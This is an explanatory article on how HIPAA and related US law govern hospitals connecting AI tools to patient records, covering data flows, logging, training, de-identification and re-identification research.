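# Privacy and Security Rules for Connecting AI to Hospital Patient Data

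## What happens to patient data when a hospital connects an AI system?

Hospitals store patient records in electronic health record (EHR) software, which staff use to write notes, order tests and medicines, and look up results. A growing number of hospitals connect AI systems, mostly language models, to the EHR so that clinicians can ask questions about a chart or get a first draft of a document. Each connection copies patient data to new places, and health-privacy law governs most of those copies. In the United States, that law is chiefly the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), along with the privacy, security and breach rules that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under it.

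HIPAA is much older than today's AI. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that the law does not directly address training a model, running one or logging what people type into it. Engineers therefore have to turn general legal duties into design decisions, often without a shared guide.

Hospitals are already connecting AI systems to patient data at scale. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied Scout, a tool at Duke University Health System in North Carolina that answers questions about one patient's chart and cites the note or result behind each claim. In eleven months, 2,635 people ran 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patient records. Two thirds of the users started in the 29 days after Duke opened Scout to practitioners across its hospitals in July 2026.

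### A hospital and its discharge tool

A hypothetical but ordinary hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, or about 55 a day. Each patient needs a discharge summary, which *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) describes as a document compiled from the notes of the stay, covering what happened in hospital, the final diagnosis and the follow-up care. Clinicians spend a lot of time writing these summaries. The hospital wants an AI tool that reads the notes, laboratory results and medication lists and produces a draft for a physician to correct and sign.

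Nearly everything the tool reads is protected health information (PHI), HIPAA's term for identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care that is held by an organisation HIPAA covers or by its contractor. For example, a potassium result with a name attached is PHI in the hospital's files but not in a diary the patient keeps at home.

HIPAA directly binds covered entities, which HHS lists as health-care providers, health plans, and clearinghouses (which convert health data into standard formats). A provider counts only if it sends information electronically in certain standard transactions. Hospitals do, so the example hospital is a covered entity. A company that handles PHI on the hospital's behalf, such as an AI vendor, is a business associate, and the two must first sign a business associate agreement (BAA). The BAA sets out the vendor's work for the hospital and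 commits the vendor to protecting the data. The vendor also answers directly to the government for certain breaches of the rules. If the vendor passes PHI to a subcontractor, such as a cloud company whose machines it rents, it needs a similar agreement with that subcontractor, according to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*. A company that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate does not have to follow HIPAA.

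Three main sets of rules apply. According to HHS, the Privacy Rule limits how covered entities may use and disclose PHI without the patient's authorisation and gives patients rights over their records, including the right to a copy. The Security Rule requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic PHI, according to HHS's *The Security Rule*. HHS explains that, under the Breach Notification Rule, a hospital must notify the affected patients, HHS and sometimes the media after a breach of unsecured PHI, while a business associate must notify the hospital.

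HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, adds that covered entities then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July 2027. The amendments formally define "electronic health record" to include imaging, laboratory and billing data as well as what clinicians write.

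### One request, from the record to the log

A 71-year-old woman is going home after six days in hospital with pneumonia. Her physician opens her chart and requests a draft summary. At this point her data is in the EHR's database, held by either the hospital or the EHR vendor, acting as the hospital's business associate.

The discharge tool is a separate program, and it needs a way in. That way is an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another, with a fixed form for the answers. For health records the usual standard is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a record into units called resources. A Patient resource holds demographic details, for instance, and an Encounter resource the dates and setting of a stay. Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues (2026), in *EHRSummarizer*, describe a design for a summarising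 tool that works this way, which they have demonstrated only on synthetic and test records. Their list of resources doubles as a list of traps:

| FHIR resource | What the discharge tool finds there | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Current and past diagnoses | Problem lists may be out of date or incomplete |
| Observation | Laboratory values and vital signs | Coding varies from site to site |
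| MedicationRequest | Medication orders | An order does not prove that the patient takes the drug |
| AllergyIntolerance | Allergies and adverse reactions | A missing entry can look like "no allergies" |
| DocumentReference | Narrative notes and reports | Not every site makes it available |

The EHR sends the requested resources only if the request carries a valid credential, which the tool obtains through the OAuth 2.0 standard. The discharge tool's working memory then holds the first copy of the woman's data outside the EHR. If the tool runs on the hospital's own server, the hospital holds that copy. If the vendor runs the tool, the vendor holds it, and PHI has left the hospital before any AI model processes it, which a hospital can miss if it asks only where the model runs.

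The amount of data sent also depends on the system's design. Kazemzadeh and colleagues fetch a targeted set of resources rather than the whole chart. Scout's users can set a time window. The median model fee was $1.51 for a task on a patient's entire history and $0.13 for a task confined to the last 30 days. Fees rise with the amount of text, so the wider window probably sends many times more text. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the all-time option with a two-year window. Yeh and colleagues report this change when discussing costs, but it also keeps old records out of the prompt.

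The tool then builds the prompt, which is the text the model receives. It sorts the resources by topic, keeps the dates, removes repeated entries and adds instructions, for example to summarise only what the record contains and to recommend no treatment. In the design by Kazemzadeh and colleagues, the tool would also label each topic so that the model can distinguish "we asked and found no allergies" from "the allergy request failed". Without such labels, a network fault could cause a false statement in a summary. The prompt is a second copy of the patient's data, shorter than the first but still PHI, and whoever runs the tool holds it. Some tools make another copy at this stage by building a search index from the patient's notes, and Dhiman advises hospitals to secure that index like any other store of PHI.

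Next the prompt goes to the model. A local model runs on computers that the hospital controls, so the data stays there. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a platform of this kind at a Japanese university hospital. A cloud model runs on a vendor's computers, which the hospital reaches over a network. The vendor, and perhaps its own cloud supplier, then has a copy of the data about the woman's stay. Scout appears to work this way, since Yeh and colleagues price its models at the rates of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. The vendor does not have to keep the copy. Its system can be stateless, meaning that it processes the prompt, returns the answer and discards the text. The hospital cannot see from outside whether a vendor does this, so it is a matter for the contract.

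The draft that comes back to the physician's screen is also PHI. Once she signs it, it becomes part of the permanent record in the EHR and other clinicians will rely on it, so mistakes at this step are serious. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke testing a discharge-summary task in Scout found that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. No faulty draft had reached a chart, and Duke changed the task so that Scout copies medication information word for word and does no arithmetic on doses.

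### What stays behind in the log

The physician's request for a summary probably leaves a record that remains after the patient goes home. Software usually keeps logs, and HIPAA's Security Rule requires a hospital to be able to record and examine activity in any system that contains electronic PHI. An AI tool's log can contain much more than who opened what and when. If it stores whole prompts and answers, after a year the example hospital will have a second archive with a condensed version of all 20,000 stays.

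Duke deliberately keeps such a log because its security reviewers wanted an audit trail that could be independently verified. The developers sent Scout's prompts and responses to an index that Duke already maintained for PHI. The log lets the team find the users whom a defect may have affected, but it would also be valuable to an intruder. Dhiman warns that hospitals easily leave prompt logs, search indexes and test datasets out of their breach plans because nobody thinks of them as patient records.

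He recommends switching off or redacting prompt logs that contain PHI, but he also wants an audit trail detailed enough to reconstruct who saw which PHI through the AI system, including prompts and retrieved text. Kazemzadeh and colleagues suggest keeping the finished summary, a note of which requests succeeded and a minimal log, and deleting the raw data. That seems a sensible default for the discharge tool, but if a summary turns out to be wrong six months later, the hospital may no longer be able to see exactly what text the model was given.

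A cloud vendor may also keep its own log on its machines. The hospital would then have PHI in an archive that its staff cannot search or delete.

### Using a model and training one

In the request above, the model reads the woman's data, but answering does not change its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Her data can outlast the request only in copies outside the model: the tool's memory, the index, the log and the signed summary. A hospital can list those copies, restrict access to them and delete most of them.

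Training is different because it changes the model's weights. The developer runs many records through the model and adjusts the weights until its output improves. The model can memorise parts of those records and reproduce them later, so, as Dhiman points out, the model itself may contain PHI. Someone who has never had access to the EHR might then extract a fragment of a patient's record by asking the right questions. There is also no simple way to remove one patient's data from the model, because deleting her file from the training data does not change the weights.

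Drafting a summary and training a vendor's next product also differ legally, because much depends on the purpose under the Privacy Rule. Drafting supports the care of the patient whose record the model processes, while training benefits the vendor and its future customers. A hospital that has agreed to drafting has not necessarily agreed to training. The BAA must state specifically what the vendor has been hired to do. Dhiman recommends that it explicitly address hosting, training, logging and evaluation, whereas a contract written for older software might mention only storage.

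Many common uses of patient data fall between caring for the patient and training a model. Developers read logs to find faults, build test sets from real cases and study how people use the tool. At Duke, every Scout user accepts that the health system logs their use for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. For their study, Yeh and colleagues used a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to sort 46,485 distinct prompts by purpose, under a protocol from Duke's research ethics board. None of that work trained Scout's model or was part of caring for the patient in the chart. The example hospital will want to use its own logs in similar ways, and it cannot assume that permission to draft summaries covers those uses.

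Each time a hospital connects an AI system to patient records, it has to answer three questions: whether it may use the data for this purpose, where the data may be processed, and who or what may open the record. Location matters because each machine along the way can keep a copy, and access matters because a program now sends the request instead of a physician.

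## What patient data may an AI system use, and for what purposes?

The Privacy Rule has no separate provisions for AI. A hospital that wants to give patient records to a model therefore has to identify the purpose, and the conditions for that purpose are the same as if a clerk did the work by hand.

### Treatment, payment, operations and research

Under 45 CFR 164.506, a hospital may use PHI without the patient's authorisation for treatment, payment and health-care operations. Treatment means providing, coordinating or managing a patient's care, including consultations and referrals between providers. Payment covers billing, claims and checks on insurance cover. Health-care operations covers a long list of activities that keep a hospital running, such as quality improvement, staff training, audits and business planning. For most other purposes, the hospital needs an authorisation, which is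 a signed form that states what information will go to whom and why. Exceptions include public-health reporting and court orders.

An AI company doesn't treat patients or run a hospital, so under these three purposes it can receive PHI only as a business associate working on the hospital's behalf.

The Privacy Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a hospital has three main ways to use PHI for it. It can get an authorisation from each patient, which is slow for a new study and close to impossible for 20,000 patients discharged last year. It can ask an ethics board or privacy board for a waiver. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without the PHI. Or the hospital can prepare a limited data set, which excludes names, street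 addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers but may include dates, towns and ZIP codes. The recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in the data. A limited data set is still PHI, unlike properly de-identified data, which falls outside HIPAA.

### Five uses of AI

| Use | Purpose under the Privacy Rule | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a discharge summary | Treatment | Clear |
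| Sepsis alert | Treatment | Clear |
| Billing analytics | Payment or operations | Clear, but with limits on how much data |
| Hospital trains its own model | Operations or research, depending on the aim | Disputed at the border |
| Vendor trains its own product | None fits well | Disputed |

A sepsis alert looks for early signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. It may read the vital signs and laboratory results of every inpatient, most of whom will never develop sepsis, but it counts as treatment because clinicians use it to decide how to care for each patient. Counting the false alarms afterwards is quality improvement, which falls under operations. Billing analytics counts as payment when it is used to prepare claims and as operations when it is used to find patterns in them.

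Training the hospital's own model is harder to classify. Suppose the example hospital trains a model on five years of its discharge summaries so that drafts follow its house style. This looks like quality improvement, but the definition of operations excludes studies whose primary purpose is generalisable knowledge. If the data scientists also want to show that their method works anywhere and to share the model with other hospitals, the project starts to look like research. A plan to publish does not by itself settle whether the project is research, and plans can change once the results look good. The cautious course is to ask the ethics board before starting, as Duke's team did for its study of Scout's prompts.

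Use by vendors is the most contentious case. A business associate may use PHI only as the BAA allows, and generally only in ways the hospital itself could. The regulation, 45 CFR 164.504(e), makes exceptions for combining several hospitals' data to produce analyses for those hospitals' operations, and for the vendor's own "proper management and administration". It does not mention product development. Vendors can argue that improving a product is part of managing a software company, and that hospitals benefit from the better model, but if management includes building anything the company might later sell, the rule restricts very little. The argument is reasonable when a vendor uses a few records to fix a fault that the hospital reported, but weak when the vendor trains a model for other customers.

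A hospital also generally may not sell PHI without authorisation. Payment can include benefits in kind, so a discount on the discharge tool in return for training rights could count as a sale. To avoid a dispute, the hospital can use the BAA to forbid training, or require the vendor to rely on authorisations, a research waiver or de-identified data.

### The minimum necessary standard

Even for a permitted purpose, a hospital must generally make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for that purpose (45 CFR 164.502(b)). This applies when it uses PHI, discloses it or requests it from another organisation. Under 45 CFR 164.514(d), the hospital may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

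The exemption for treatment covers only disclosures to a health-care provider and requests by one. If the pneumonia patient's family doctor asks for her records to treat her, the hospital can send all of them. The exemption does not cover "use", which in HIPAA means handling PHI inside the organisation that holds it. For uses, the hospital must have a policy on which groups of staff need PHI and which kinds they need. HHS accepts policies that open the whole record to the clinicians treating a patient, as long as the policy states this and gives a reason.

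If the discharge tool runs on the hospital's own computers, its reading of the chart is a use, and the hospital should cover the tool in that policy. If a vendor runs the tool, the hospital is disclosing PHI to a business associate, and an AI vendor is not usually a health-care provider. The vendor could argue that the tool is only an instrument of the physician, who may see everything, which has some force for a draft she requested and will sign, but not for the vendor's logs or test sets. The hospital would be safer assuming that the standard applies, recording why the tool gets the data it does, and building the limit into the tool's OAuth scopes.

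### Does a model need the whole chart?

A serious argument for giving a model all the patient data is that nobody knows in advance which old fact will matter. The pneumonia patient may have reacted badly to an antibiotic nine years ago, and the only trace may be one emergency-room note, because nobody updated the allergy list. A tool that reads only the current stay would miss that note, and its summary could recommend the same drug. The argument applies even more to training, because a developer who picks the fields beforehand has to guess which ones will predict the outcome.

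The argument against sending the whole chart is that a discharge summary covers one stay, and most of a long chart has nothing to do with it. Sending everything puts a miscarriage from the 1990s or old marriage counselling into a prompt, and perhaps into a log, for no benefit. The tool could also find the antibiotic reaction by searching the older notes only for allergies and adverse reactions. Duke's two-year limit on Scout is only weak evidence that less data is enough, because cost seems to have been a reason for it, and a shorter prompt can still leave out something important.

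The regulation requires a specific justification for using the whole chart, and "more context might help" is not specific. The example hospital could test whether the whole chart helps by drafting summaries for 200 past discharges, each once from the whole chart and once from only the stay plus the patient's allergies, long-term diagnoses and regular medicines. Physicians would then count the serious omissions without knowing which draft was which. If the whole chart prevented six serious omissions in the 200 summaries, that would be about 600 a year across 20,000 discharges, which would justify using it. If it prevented none, the hospital should stop sending the whole chart.

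The patient data an AI system needs depends on its use. Developers fix a sepsis alert's inputs when they build it, so an alert that runs on forty vital signs and laboratory values does not need access to clinical notes. Limiting data is hardest during training, because developers cannot show that a field is useless until they have tried it. One compromise is to explore the full charts of a small sample of patients, then train at scale on only the fields that helped.

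### S. 3097 and rules for AI

A Senate bill, S. 3097, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, would require HHS to address this question, though it is mostly about health data outside HIPAA, such as data from wearables and apps. Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced it in November 2025. The original bill called only for guidance on how minimum necessary applies to AI, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. The committee then replaced the whole text, approved the new version 22–0 on 30 July 2026 and reported it to the Senate on 4 August.

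The new version would require HHS to write binding regulations within a year of enactment on the minimum necessary standard for information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" an AI model, according to the clause quoted in Budhraja's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (2026), a post on a health-data company's blog. HHS would also have to review the rules at least every three years, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026). Because the clause covers operation as well as training, the rules could apply to a finished product like the discharge tool. As Budhraja points out, they could limit how much of a chart goes into each prompt.

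*A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, an article from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, concludes that the bill would change nothing for hospitals. That seems right for most of the bill but not for the AI clause, which names protected health information alongside consumer data and cites 45 CFR 164.502(b). It is unclear how strict the rules would be, because the clause sets no limit of its own. HHS could require a reason for every field or could declare the whole chart acceptable for treatment.

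The bill does not appear to have moved since it went onto the Senate's calendar on 4 August, the last action shown in the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *U.S. Legislative Tracker*. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Cassidy lost his primary in May, according to Techdirt's *Post Loss Clarity* (2026), so he will not be in the next Congress to reintroduce it. A successor bill has some chance, given the unanimous vote and a Democratic cosponsor, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire.

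HHS also faces pressure from outside Congress. In December 2025, it asked for comments on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. EPIC (2026), a privacy research and advocacy group in Washington, replied that HHS should focus on protecting patients and their data rather than deregulation.

### The November 2026 amendments

The Privacy Rule amendments of 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848) are final, unlike S. 3097. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test* gives 19 July 2027 as the compliance date for hospitals. According to GAO report B-338944, HHS aims to remove obstacles to patients' access to their records and to care coordination, in which a patient's providers work to one plan. AI is not among those aims. HHS first posted the proposal in December 2020, according to the California Hospital Association's *Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule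 to Support, and Remove Barriers* (2021). ChatGPT was released almost two years later.

The clearest gains are for patients. Pennic reports that a hospital will have 15 calendar days instead of 30 to answer a request for records, with one possible extension of 30 days. The right of access will explicitly include receiving electronic records through a personal health app if the hospital can produce them in that form, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026).

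The amendments do less for hospital AI. Nothing in HHS's stated aims would give a vendor new grounds for training on PHI. The changes to care coordination could matter more, because Pennic lists disclosures to social services and to home- and community-based services among the rule's subjects. A discharge tool that drafts referrals to them may therefore have a stronger legal basis. The 2020 proposal would also have exempted some care coordination for individual patients from the minimum necessary standard. The proposed exemption covered disclosures to and requests by providers and health plans, not the training of models, and a hospital should check the final text before relying on it.

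Hospitals that are revising their BAAs because of the amendments can also add terms on AI training and prompt logs. HHS has allowed an extended transition period for revising certain BAAs.

### Records that patients give to a chatbot

Faster access will probably put more records into AI systems that HIPAA does not govern. If the pneumonia patient downloads her discharge summary and pastes it into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA does not bind the AI company, because the company is working for her and not for the hospital. The hospital's copy is still PHI, but what happens to her copy depends on the company's privacy policy, consumer-protection law and state law. She may not need to paste anything, because ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, lets users in the United States connect their medical records.

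Some federal protection remains when HIPAA doesn't apply. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined GoodRx, a company that helps people find drug discounts, $1.5 million for sharing users' prescription and health information with Facebook and Google after promising not to. The Petrie-Flom Center cites this as a case where HIPAA never applied. The FTC also has a breach-notification rule for health apps outside HIPAA. Both protections are narrower than HIPAA, since action like that against GoodRx depends largely on what the company promised, and the notification rule depends on a breach.

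Whether HIPAA still covers records depends on whom the software serves. The November amendments distinguish apps used mainly by or for the patient from products that act for a health-care organisation, and Health Data Management notes that one technology company can offer both. HIPAA covers a chatbot that the hospital provides through its patient portal under a BAA, even if the same company's public chatbot is not covered. A physician who pastes a chart into the public chatbot, unlike a patient who does the same, has disclosed PHI without a BAA, and the hospital is responsible.

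As introduced, S. 3097 would have required companies that receive a patient's records through the patient's right of access to tell the patient that HIPAA no longer protected the records. The committee's version has no such requirement, according to Alston & Bird.

### Substance-use records and state law

HIPAA treats nearly all PHI alike, however sensitive it is. The main exception is psychotherapy notes, which therapists keep apart from the rest of the record and which usually require specific authorisation to disclose (Congressional Research Service, *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). A 2024 HHS rule added protection for reproductive-health information, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down in June 2025.

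Addiction treatment records have their own regulations, 42 CFR Part 2, which cover federally assisted programmes that treat substance-use disorders. In a general hospital, that usually means an addiction unit or staff whose main job is addiction treatment, not an emergency physician who treats an overdose. The biggest difference from HIPAA is that the programme generally needs the patient's written consent before it discloses records, even for treatment.

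HHS relaxed these rules in 2024. One consent can now cover treatment, payment and operations, and a hospital that receives records under that consent can share them under HIPAA's rules, according to ICD10monitor's *Important HIPAA Changes You Should Know About*. Compliance was due by 16 February 2026, The HIPAA Journal reports. The records still cannot be used in legal proceedings against the patient without consent or a court order.

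Suppose the pneumonia patient also attends the hospital's addiction clinic and has never signed a consent. If the discharge tool fetches every available note, it could put the clinic's notes into a summary that goes to a nursing home. If the hospital blocks those notes, the summary may omit her methadone, which interacts dangerously with many common medicines. A better solution is to label the clinic's records, check for consent before the tool reads them, and warn the physician when the tool has left something out. The warning also needs careful wording, because "addiction records withheld" would reveal that she has been treated for addiction.

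HIPAA overrides contrary state laws only when they protect privacy less, so stricter state laws still apply. Many states have special rules for HIV tests, mental-health care or genetic information. Washington and Nevada also have laws on consumer health data. Washington's law lets individuals sue, as Budhraja notes, though it is aimed mainly at companies outside HIPAA. California's medical-confidentiality law lets patients sue a provider that negligently releases their information. A hospital group with sites in three states may therefore need to filter data differently in each state, even for the same model.

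### Lawsuits by patients

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so they use state law, contracts and general privacy claims. The best-known case over AI is *Dinerstein v. Google*. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google several years of patient records for research on predicting events such as readmission. The centre removed names and other identifiers but left in treatment dates and free-text notes. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued both organisations in 2019. He argued that Google could identify patients by combining the dates with location data it held, and that the university had in effect sold the records for a licence to use the resulting models.

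A trial judge dismissed the case in 2020. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because Dinerstein had not alleged that Google had identified him or anyone else, and so had no standing to sue. The contract prohibited Google from trying to identify patients. The appeals court did not decide whether the transfer was lawful, though the case is sometimes cited as a victory for data-sharing. The case shows how hard it is for patients to get a ruling when they cannot point to a concrete harm.

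Suits over AI note-taking may avoid that obstacle, because they concern recordings of the patients' own conversations. In November 2025 Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego. He alleged that a clinician had used Abridge, an AI tool that turns conversations into clinical notes, to record his appointment without asking him. According to his complaint, he found out by reading his medical notes, which falsely stated that he had agreed. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. HIPAA permits note-taking for treatment, but that does not satisfy the recording law.

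These disputes can also involve vendors using recordings to train their models. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about an AI tool for customer-service calls, a federal judge in California let the claims proceed in 2025 because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own models. On that view, the vendor is an outsider listening in, not just the client's recording device. Other judges in California have looked at whether the vendor actually used the data for itself. A contract that forbids training helps the hospital a good deal under their approach, but it may not be enough under *Ambriz* if the vendor could still train on the recordings.

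## When does removing identifiers take data outside the rules?

A vendor that wants to train AI on a hospital's records can avoid most disputes over purpose by first removing whatever identifies the patients. The Privacy Rule does not restrict de-identified data, so a company may train on it, keep it or sell it without anyone's permission. SAN's *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret* values the trade in de-identified data at over $9 billion.

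De-identification is of little use in the discharge tool's daily work, because a nursing home needs a summary with a name and dates on it, but it matters for the vendor's training data, test sets and stored prompts. According to HHS guidance, a vendor may de-identify a hospital's PHI only if the BAA authorises it. Hospitals should look for that clause, because if a BAA forbids training on PHI but allows de-identification, the vendor can remove the identifiers and train on the result.

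### Safe Harbor and Expert Determination

HIPAA offers two methods, both in 45 CFR 164.514. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household members, but may keep clinicians' names. The identifiers include names, phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. The hospital keeps only the year of each date and groups ages over 89 as "90 or older". It also removes places smaller than a state, but may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people share them. The last of the 18 kinds covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

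In the pneumonia patient's record, her age of 71 could remain, but her admission date would become "2026" and each potassium result would lose its day and month. Losing these dates would make it harder for a developer to model how patients change from one day to the next.

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone. HHS reads this as clear and direct knowledge. For example, if a note describes the patient as a former president of the state university or mentions a multiple birth that newspapers covered, the hospital has to remove that detail. Merely knowing that researchers have published ways to re-identify patients does not count, so a hospital that knows about the experiments described below can still rely on Safe Harbor.

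Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical experience finds that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents why. The expert must consider who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably get. HHS sets no numerical limit on the risk and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree. An expert might keep the exact dates that Safe Harbor forbids and compensate by grouping ages into five-year bands or deleting the records of the most unusual patients. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings, because computers improve and more outside data becomes available.

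The limited data set, which hospitals can use for research, is easy to confuse with de-identified data because it also lacks names.

| | Safe Harbor | Expert Determination | Limited data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dates | No, year only | If the expert accepts them | Yes |
| Town and full ZIP code | No | If the expert accepts them | Yes |
| Still PHI | No | No | Yes |
| Agreement with the recipient | Optional | Optional | Required |
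| Purposes | Any | Any | Research, public health, health-care operations |

A hospital may have to notify patients if a thief steals a limited data set, but HIPAA does not require notice if the stolen data was properly de-identified. European law uses a different standard and often still treats coded records as personal data.

### Finding identifiers in free text

HHS requires a listed identifier to be removed wherever it appears, in database columns or free-text notes, if it is recognisable as one. Deleting a column labelled "date of birth" is simpler than cleaning a note that reads "daughter Karen will drive her back to Millbrook on the 14th". Under the guidance, a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" may stay if nobody can tell whether it is the patient's home or the site of a car crash.

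The oldest tools for removing identifiers use patterns, such as the shape of a phone number, and dictionaries of names and places. Later ones use neural networks trained on notes in which people had marked the identifiers. Newer tools prompt a language model to list the identifiers in a note. Researchers score all of them on recall (the share of identifiers the tool finds) and precision (the share of its removals that were identifiers).

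*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a free tool that combines all these approaches on one workstation. Its language model, Gemma 4, reads a note in overlapping chunks and lists the identifiers it finds, and the software discards any that do not occur in the note. The tool then removes everything that any detector flagged. If one detector fails, the tool returns nothing, so a crash cannot be mistaken for a note with no identifiers. Burkin compared two versions of the tool with older tools on 1,307 intensive-care nursing notes and 494 discharge summaries, all with realistic fakes in place of the original identifiers.

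| Tool | Nursing notes: recall / precision | Discharge summaries: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Burkin's tool, all detectors | 98.9% / 54.3% | 95.3% / 95.9% |
| Burkin's tool, patterns and language model | 96.5% / 83.2% | 94.0% / 99.3% |
| deid (rules and dictionaries) | 97.3% / 72.6% | 92.1% / 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn (neural network) | 96.1% / 63.6% | 73.8% / 98.3% |
| Philter (rules and dictionaries) | 91.5% / 6.7% | 99.4% / 72.5% |
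| OpenAI Privacy Filter (neural network) | 32.9% / 59.2% | 28.8% / 96.4% |

The tools rank differently on the two sets of notes, so a vendor's single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how a tool will do on a particular hospital's notes. deid had an advantage on the nursing notes because its developers built it on them. Stanford/Penn did badly on the discharge summaries almost entirely because it missed names that Burkin had generated to fill unlabelled gaps, and it found over 99% of the other identifiers. The scoring is also lenient, since an identifier counts as found if the tool removes any part of it. Philter removed at least part of 99.4% of the identifiers in the discharge summaries, but only 83% of their characters.

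Tests on real notes give lower figures. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, with 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision on a basic prompt. Stanford's TiDE, an older system, reached 75.9% recall, though without the list of each patient's known identifiers that it normally uses. The language models' lead was much smaller on 49 neurology notes from the same hospital.

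Many of Sonnet's misses were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. When the researchers named these categories in the prompt, the model caught 48 of the 61 it had missed. The models also flagged 414 identifiers that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and judged them all to be PHI. That is a strict reading of the catch-all, since HHS lets clinicians' names stay, but it shows that published recall figures depend on annotators who also miss identifiers. The basic prompt's recall on the ten notes with the most disagreement fell from 97% to 85% after the annotators added the missing terms.

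Having a model recheck the work did not help much. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 multi-step systems, and none beat a single pass with a good prompt on the study's combined score. When Burkin had the language model review its own findings, it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

### What 99% recall leaves behind

Suppose each note contains ten identifiers, and a tool has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.99 to the power of 10, or 90.4%, so about 9.6% of notes keep at least one identifier. At the example hospital, that is about 1,900 of the 20,000 discharge summaries written each year.

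Ten identifiers is low for a long note. The Texas notes averaged 53, and Burkin's discharge summaries averaged 59. With 53 identifiers per note, 99% recall means missing at least one in 41% of notes, and 96% recall means missing at least one in about 89%.

Because real errors are not independent, missed identifiers are likely to appear in fewer notes than this calculation suggests, with more in each. A tool that misses an unusual surname once, for example, will probably miss it throughout the note. Most missed identifiers are also less revealing than a name. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes, and a stranger could learn very little from "14 March" on its own.

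Software that misses 1% of identifiers still breaches Safe Harbor, which makes no allowance for errors. A hospital that runs software over 20,000 summaries and checks none of them by hand cannot be confident that it has met the standard. Expert Determination suits free text better, because the expert can measure the error rate on a sample of the hospital's own notes and judge what the missed identifiers would reveal. The expert can also have the software replace identifiers with realistic fakes instead of blanks, so that a reader who sees a daughter named "Karen" cannot tell whether the name is real.

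### Can a language model work out who the patient is?

Even with every identifier removed, a note still describes one person's illness, and someone may be able to match it to a name. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed this in the 1990s by matching a data set without names to public records and finding the Massachusetts governor's medical records. In 2000 she estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out 87% of Americans. Her work shaped Safe Harbor, which allows at most the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code. HHS cites an estimate that those two details and sex together single out only about 0.04%.

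Sweeney later matched newspaper reports of accidents and illnesses to hospital discharge data that Washington State released. She found a unique match for 35 of 81 named patients, as Palacios and colleagues recount. The state's data included ZIP codes, so this was not a test of Safe Harbor.

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack to re-identify patients from cleaned notes. They used Philter to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from a cleaned note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the area was rich or poor, and the note's year and month. The simulated attacker searched a patient database for everyone who matched the predictions and picked one at random. At its best setting, the attack named the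 right patient 0.34% of the time, or about once in 290 attempts. Guessing the most common value for every fact would succeed 0.0091% of the time, or about once in 11,000 attempts.

The experiment made the attack easier than a real one in some ways and harder in others. The attacker had a complete list of the hospital's patients and thousands of its notes labelled with the right answers, which few outsiders could get. Philter also misses some identifiers, which may have helped the attacker. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and a real attacker would not choose at random from the final list.

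In *DIRI*, an earlier study, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) matched 9% of masked notes to the right heart-failure patient in a database of several thousand, where a random guess would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. They selected notes unusually rich in identifying details, so the figure does not apply to ordinary notes.

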